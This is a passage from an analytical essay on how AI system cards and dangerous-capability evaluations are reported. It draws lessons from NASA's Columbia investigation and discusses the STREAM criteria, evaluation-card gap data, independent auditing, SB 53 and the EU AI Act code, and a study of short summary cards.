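The same could happen with AI. METR agreed with Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research but not with the evidence for it. A reader who remembered only "very low" would have been right about that model but would not have known that a similar survey would be weak evidence about a stronger one. The argument therefore has to cover misplaced confidence as well as false beliefs about the current model.

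If a developer admits that its evidence is weak and releases the model anyway, the first premise is false. Critics can still object to the decision, but the card has served its purpose. A thorough card can also give weak evidence more authority than it deserves. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", where a developer presents complete documentation as a sign of good testing, even though completeness shows only that the documentation is adequate.

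### A plain caveat that nobody reads

A clearly worded caveat may still have no effect. At the review before STS-113, the tank engineers stated in their charts that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue". Senior officials objected strongly and insisted on calling it an "accepted risk", a danger that was known and tolerated but not zero. They were right to correct the wording, and they did so at NASA's most rigorous review. Yet according to the board, managers began Columbia's flight believing that foam strikes were not a safety-of-flight issue, and the same review had reinforced that belief.

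People often don't see the caveat in a system card at all. The NTIA compares technical documents of this kind to dense privacy disclosures, which put a heavy burden on consumers. Plain wording doesn't excuse an author who puts the caveat where people won't look. But if it is beside the rating on the first page and people ignore it, the author hasn't hidden it, and better writing is unlikely to help much.

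A public document has one advantage over a NASA briefing, because a single careful reader can alert everyone else. NASA's managers had to rely mostly on Don McCormack's spoken summary. Few people will open section 4.5.8.2.2 of Anthropic's report, but a journalist put its contents in a headline. This safeguard depends on specialists willing to read very long documents, and even Mowshowitz, who does so regularly, called the August report "a rough one to fully get through".

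### The version of the argument that survives

The comparison with the Boeing slides does not hold for system cards in general. Leading developers openly report many unwelcome findings, executives base their decisions on fuller material than the cards, and a developer can usually stop a problem with a hosted model once someone notices it.

A narrower argument still holds. If an outsider who still has a decision to make relies on a published summary, leaving out a weakness in the evidence that would change the decision can cause a serious mistake. The mistake can last until someone notices it if the model is hosted, and may be permanent if the model is downloadable. This is true even if no one is dishonest and the body of the report explains the weakness fully.

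The argument is strongest for capable downloadable models, but most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic's hosted models, because Anthropic has published so much. If critics are harder on a company that admits its mistakes than on one that publishes nothing, other developers will have a reason to disclose less.

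## Reporting rules that keep a caveat with its conclusion

### Written reports instead of slides

NASA first addressed its use of slides. In May 2004 its new Engineering and Safety Center, which investigates technical concerns independently of the programmes, released its first four assessments. *Safety assessments released on four NASA projects* (Government Executive, 2004) reports that the centre's director, Ralph Roe, said the biggest lesson was to curb "PowerPoint engineering" and told reporters that engineers "need to go back to writing engineering reports."

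The centre followed its own advice by publishing four technical reports and a four-page newsletter that summarized them. People in a hurry could read the newsletter, and anyone who doubted it could check the reports.

Written reports help most with the problem Crippen and colleagues described, which was that nobody could later reconstruct why NASA had made a decision. Such reports might also have prompted Boeing's engineers to connect the size of the foam with their claim about Crater. But the Mission Management Team would still have received the finding through Don McCormack's spoken summary. Roe's call did not change habits quickly either. More than a year later, Crippen and colleagues were still asking for data and getting presentations, and in 2006 the fuel-tank engineers again made their case in slides.

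The centre's powers and funding may have mattered more than its advice on writing. It could stop a flight, and no single programme funded it. It held up the experimental X-43A aircraft until one team member's disagreement about the aerodynamics had been properly addressed. During Columbia's flight, by contrast, the engineers who wanted pictures had to prove they needed them.

### Rating a model for the job at hand

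NASA's other reform dealt with results used outside the tested range. The accident board had found that nobody fully presented the assumptions behind the damage analysis, or their uncertainties, to either the Mission Evaluation Room or the Mission Management Team. NASA started work on a standard for models and simulations in May 2005 and issued the permanent version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, uses Crater as its case study of why the agency needed the standard.

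NASA's modeling standard mainly regulates what analysts tell decision-makers, not how they build models. NASA uses models for everything from airflow to radiation, and no single document could tell all those specialists how to work, but the standard could require them to report how far to trust their results.

Whether the standard covers a model depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong decision could be and how much the model influences that decision. If the decision could end in catastrophe, the standard applies to any model with at least a moderate influence, which would almost certainly have included Crater. If the influence is minor, managers and the engineering authority may decide whether to apply the standard.

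In the 2008 version of the standard, analysts rated a model on eight factors, each from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. The table applies six of those factors to Crater as the engineers used it in January 2003. The ratings are rough because the standard did not exist then.

| Factor | What the engineers had | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with real results | Tests on single tiles with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches | Low |
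| Quality of the inputs | Estimates from film, between 800 and 1,920 cubic inches | Low |
| Uncertainty of the result | Several scenarios, but no range of error for the predicted depth | Low |
| Sensitivity to the inputs | Calculations with different speeds, angles and coating strengths | Middling |
| Earlier use | Ice strikes on launch day, never a shuttle in orbit | Low to middling |
| Analyst's qualifications | Formal training and two previous uses | Middling |

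The top line of the rating form, which covers agreement with real results, would have been the most useful. A 3 required experiments on the kind of problem being analyzed, and the engineers had none with a piece of foam anywhere near this size. On slide 6 they presented Crater's record with small pieces as a reason for confidence, when on the form it would have been a reason for a low mark.

However, a low rating for Crater could also have done harm. Crater had predicted holes deeper than the tiles, and the engineers discounted that prediction. A manager who saw that Crater was unreliable might have felt even safer ignoring it. The reassuring conclusion rested on the engineers' untested judgment that the dense layer of each tile would stop the foam, which would have scored close to 0 on the same scale for agreement with real results. A rating therefore has to cover whatever the conclusion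 rests on, including any expert opinion that has replaced the model's result.

Blattnig, Green and colleagues' *Towards a Credibility Assessment of Models and Simulations* presents an early version of the scale that separates the rigour analysts have achieved from the rigour required. Managers need both because a score of 2 means little if they don't know that the decision calls for a 4.

The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), has 43 requirements, and analysts now rate a model's general capability separately from its results in a particular use. Crater might have rated reasonably well on capability, since it was adequate for small debris, but badly on its results for Columbia. However, NASA only "highly" recommends the standard for critical decisions. Its programmes decide whether to make the standard binding, and they can adjust the requirements with the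 engineering authority's approval.

### What STREAM asks developers to state

AI developers have no shared equivalent of NASA's rating form. The closest is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). It covers tests that use a fixed set of questions or tasks to measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

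| Group | What a developer should state | A problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would show that it has or lacks the ability | A test that can no longer rule out the danger |
| Test | Number and type of questions; how people or models graded the answers | A benchmark altered without explanation |
| Elicitation | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and number of attempts | A low score after little effort |
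| Results | Typical and best scores, margin of error, results under other conditions | One flattering figure |
| Comparison | Scores of human experts, or another reference point | A score that means nothing by itself |
| Interpretation | Conclusion, what would have overturned it, outlook, time for review, disagreements | High scores followed by an unexplained "safe enough" |

McCaslin and colleagues give sample wording for each criterion. In one invented example, a developer commits before a test to treating a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. It would treat a higher score as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would run more tests. Readers then know what each result would mean before they see it, and the developer can't easily change its interpretation afterwards.

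In another example, three of the eight members of a safety team disagree with the rating. The developer describes each objection, reports that an outside panel split two to one, and explains how the chief executive responded. NASA's minutes for 24 January 2003 included no such information.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three companies' reports from the spring of 2025: Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4. They chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed. OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test of laboratory protocols, and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result on a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

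All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade differently. They also judged the companies by a standard that did not exist when the reports came out. Even so, the companies could have met many of the criteria by copying each other. At least one company fully or partly met each of 16 of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted, and no company met the other seven. No company gave a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

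A missing comparison can hide how capable a model is. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. One comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers who learned that the model was about as good as an expert would judge the danger very differently from readers who learned only that it was somewhat better than the previous model.

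STREAM requires a developer to put the relevant information in the model report, but not necessarily in the summary. A developer could meet every criterion late in a 300-page card and still open with a sentence that leaves out the main weakness. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that they grade the reporting and not the tests, so a high score does not show that a model is safe.

### Gaps across thousands of results

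Checking reports by hand is slow, and Reed and colleagues checked only three. The EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who study AI's broader effects, built a tool that collects published test results and flags what is missing. The coalition's paper, *Evaluation Cards*, describes the tool and gives figures for 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same test, outsiders had given 16.6 per cent of these settings and developers none. Developers may have published some of the missing settings in documents that the tool did not read.

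For 98 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so a reader usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organizations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the groups. Such differences can go unnoticed within a single table of a system card. A forum post, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, complains that in a table of coding results in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, only the figures for two of Anthropic's earlier models can be compared with each other.

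The tool has separate displays for researchers and for people in policy, which helps one card serve very different readers. It also records an absent field as a claim that nobody made, so readers can see the omission, but it can't distinguish important omissions from minor ones. A missing temperature setting and a missing warning that a test is saturated may each count as one blank.

### A system card's conclusion, rewritten

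OpenAI's judgment, in its 2025 card for o3, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats gives a chance to try out these rules. A fuller version might read:

> We think o3 is close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, but our test scores do not prove that it is not there yet. o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of our four tests, and the fourth is becoming too easy to be informative. All four tests consist of questions about biology and laboratory problems, and none measures what a novice can do in a laboratory with o3's help. We are most uncertain about how far good answers make up for a lack of practical skill. We would have placed o3 above the threshold if novices using it had completed twice as many steps of a harmless laboratory exercise as novices using only the internet.

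The rewritten paragraph gives the claim, the results, the range of the tests, the largest uncertainty and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. That last item is invented, because OpenAI did not publish one and an outsider can't supply the real one. The four test results also give no reason for the conclusion "not there yet". OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as experience of how novices fail in laboratories, which would belong in this paragraph.

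OpenAI's result on a test of virology troubleshooting also needs a caveat. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous in this respect, but OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Reed and colleagues think the models may have tied because the easier version had reached its ceiling.

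OpenAI could not have quoted SecureBio's figures in the original card because they came out later. It disclosed which format it had used, but it could have added that the format was easier and might hide an improvement. It explained a similar change clearly for a different test in the same card. It could also have added SecureBio's figures later, just as it revised the alignment section of the card for GPT-6 Astra.

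Most people will read only the summary, so the rewritten paragraph needs a short version that keeps the caveat: "o3 is probably just short of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but it already matches experts on most of our tests, so the tests cannot rule this out." At 32 words, this would fit in a press release. A journalist could easily omit a separate section on limitations, but would have to cut this sentence in half to lose the caveat.

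### Reviewers who can see the full version

Better wording can't make up for details that a developer has left out of a report. STREAM lets companies withhold sensitive details if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A developer could then keep its method of getting around a safeguard secret while the independent body confirmed that the developer had tried hard enough.

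In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, with access to internal models, records and staff. They argue that publishing more can't create enough trust by itself, because some details should stay confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while directors, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full report.

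They define four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an audit has established. At the lowest level, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. A reader who is told only that "independent experts reviewed the report" might assume the highest level of assurance when the audit provided the lowest.

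Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. This would prevent a rating from staying in use after its evidence no longer applies, as NASA's justification for flying after foam losses did. To protect auditors' independence, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties and would standardize contracts so that a company can't seek out a lenient reviewer.

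Readers who see a list of withheld evidence, like the one in METR's November study of Anthropic, know that something is missing but may not know whether it would have made them more or less worried. A reviewer who has read both the public and private versions could tell them by stating whether the public one sounds more certain. This would reveal no trade secrets, and the reviewer would catch a softened sentence even when the company had no reason to redact the details around it.

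### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now make some of this mandatory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can use a code of practice published in July 2025 to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

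| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| In public | A plan for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarizes the risk assessment | Summaries of the safety plan and model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| In confidence | Regular summaries, for the state's Office of Emergency Services, of risks from models used inside the company | The full model report, for the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release |
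| Redaction | Allowed for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons; the company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years | Companies may leave sensitive commercial and security details out of the public summary; in the AI Office's copy, only national security law can justify redactions |
| Misleading statements | Illegal if they are material and concern catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith; penalties of up to $1 million | Fines for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when it formally asks |

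Under California's redaction rule, a company can no longer cut a passage from a required document without telling readers, except where even a description of the cut would defeat its purpose. But the rule applies only to removed text, and a company can soften a finding by writing a vaguer sentence in the first place. The ban on misleading statements might cover that, though such a case would be hard to prosecute. Anthropic's sentence that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the company's best estimate, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. A court could well find that such a statement was reasonable and made in good faith, or that it was not important enough to count as a violation.

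The EU code has the better rule for attaching a caveat to a conclusion. In the model report, a company must justify why it considers the risks acceptable, describe its safety margin, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. This comes close to the last sentence of the rewritten finding on o3. The company must also give the AI Office random samples from its tests, so that officials can judge the results themselves.

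But the public gets only a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the code does not require a company to include the conditions that would undermine its safety claims. An official in Brussels may therefore know those conditions when a hospital buying the model does not. Companies could close this gap without waiting for a new law, since they have already written the sentence stating the conditions and would rarely need to redact it.

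Enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine their providers. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Neither set of rules can easily force a company to write a clear summary, because a regulator can check whether a report contains a risk assessment much more easily than whether a reader will understand it.

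### Whether a shorter document would help

All these rules add material to documents that few people finish. One response is to give most readers a short card and keep the full report for specialists. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Impact Assessment Card*. Their card summarizes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards, data and accuracy in plain language, with a QR code linking to the full report. They designed it with help from 12 people in three focus groups.

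They then recruited 235 people in the United States for an online experiment. Of these, 65 were AI developers, 65 were compliance experts, and 105 were members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each person did two tasks, one with the card and one with a longer conventional report that had much the same content. The tasks concerned two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognized customers' faces and a camera that read number plates in the car park. After reading about a system, participants wrote an e-mail of 50 to 250 words supporting or opposing it.

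Two of the researchers graded the e-mails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used. Participants also rated each document's usability on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | E-mail quality, report → card | Average time, report → card | Usability, report → card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 59 → 67 |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58 → 69 |
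| Members of the public | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 49 → 63 |

All three groups wrote better e-mails in less time with the card. Quality rose by at least one point on a five-point scale, which is a large gain. In addition, 58 per cent of the developers, 58 per cent of the compliance experts and 70 per cent of the public preferred the card. Even the experts did better with the shorter document, so a good summary also helps people who can follow the details.

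The grading may have slightly favoured the card. An e-mail earned marks for being specific and for covering topics such as risks, benefits and safeguards, which the card sets out under separate headings. Someone who followed the headings in order would have scored well without thinking hard about any of them.

More importantly for system cards, Bogucka and colleagues did not measure whether people noticed a caveat. They let each participant choose whether to support or oppose a system, so neither answer was wrong. A person could have written a specific, well-organized e-mail while believing that the face-recognition checkout was far more reliable than its tests had shown. The card would not have prevented this, because it gives each model's accuracy without confidence intervals, which the designers mention only as a possible addition. One developer who used the card suspected that "there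 may be something missing in the big picture".

The trial of medical abstracts measured what readers believed, but it did not compare short documents with long ones. An experiment for system cards could combine the two designs. Researchers would choose a model whose tests had a known, serious weakness. They would give some readers the full card, some a short card that omitted the weakness, and some a short card that stated it in the same sentence as the risk rating. They would ask all the readers whether the tests could rule out the danger, and whether they, as readers, would use the model for a task the tests did not cover. If readers of the last version did best, developers would have good evidence for stating the main caveat in the same sentence as the rating. If those readers did no better than the others, even that placement would not be enough, and regulators would have more reason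 to rely on auditors than on public reports.
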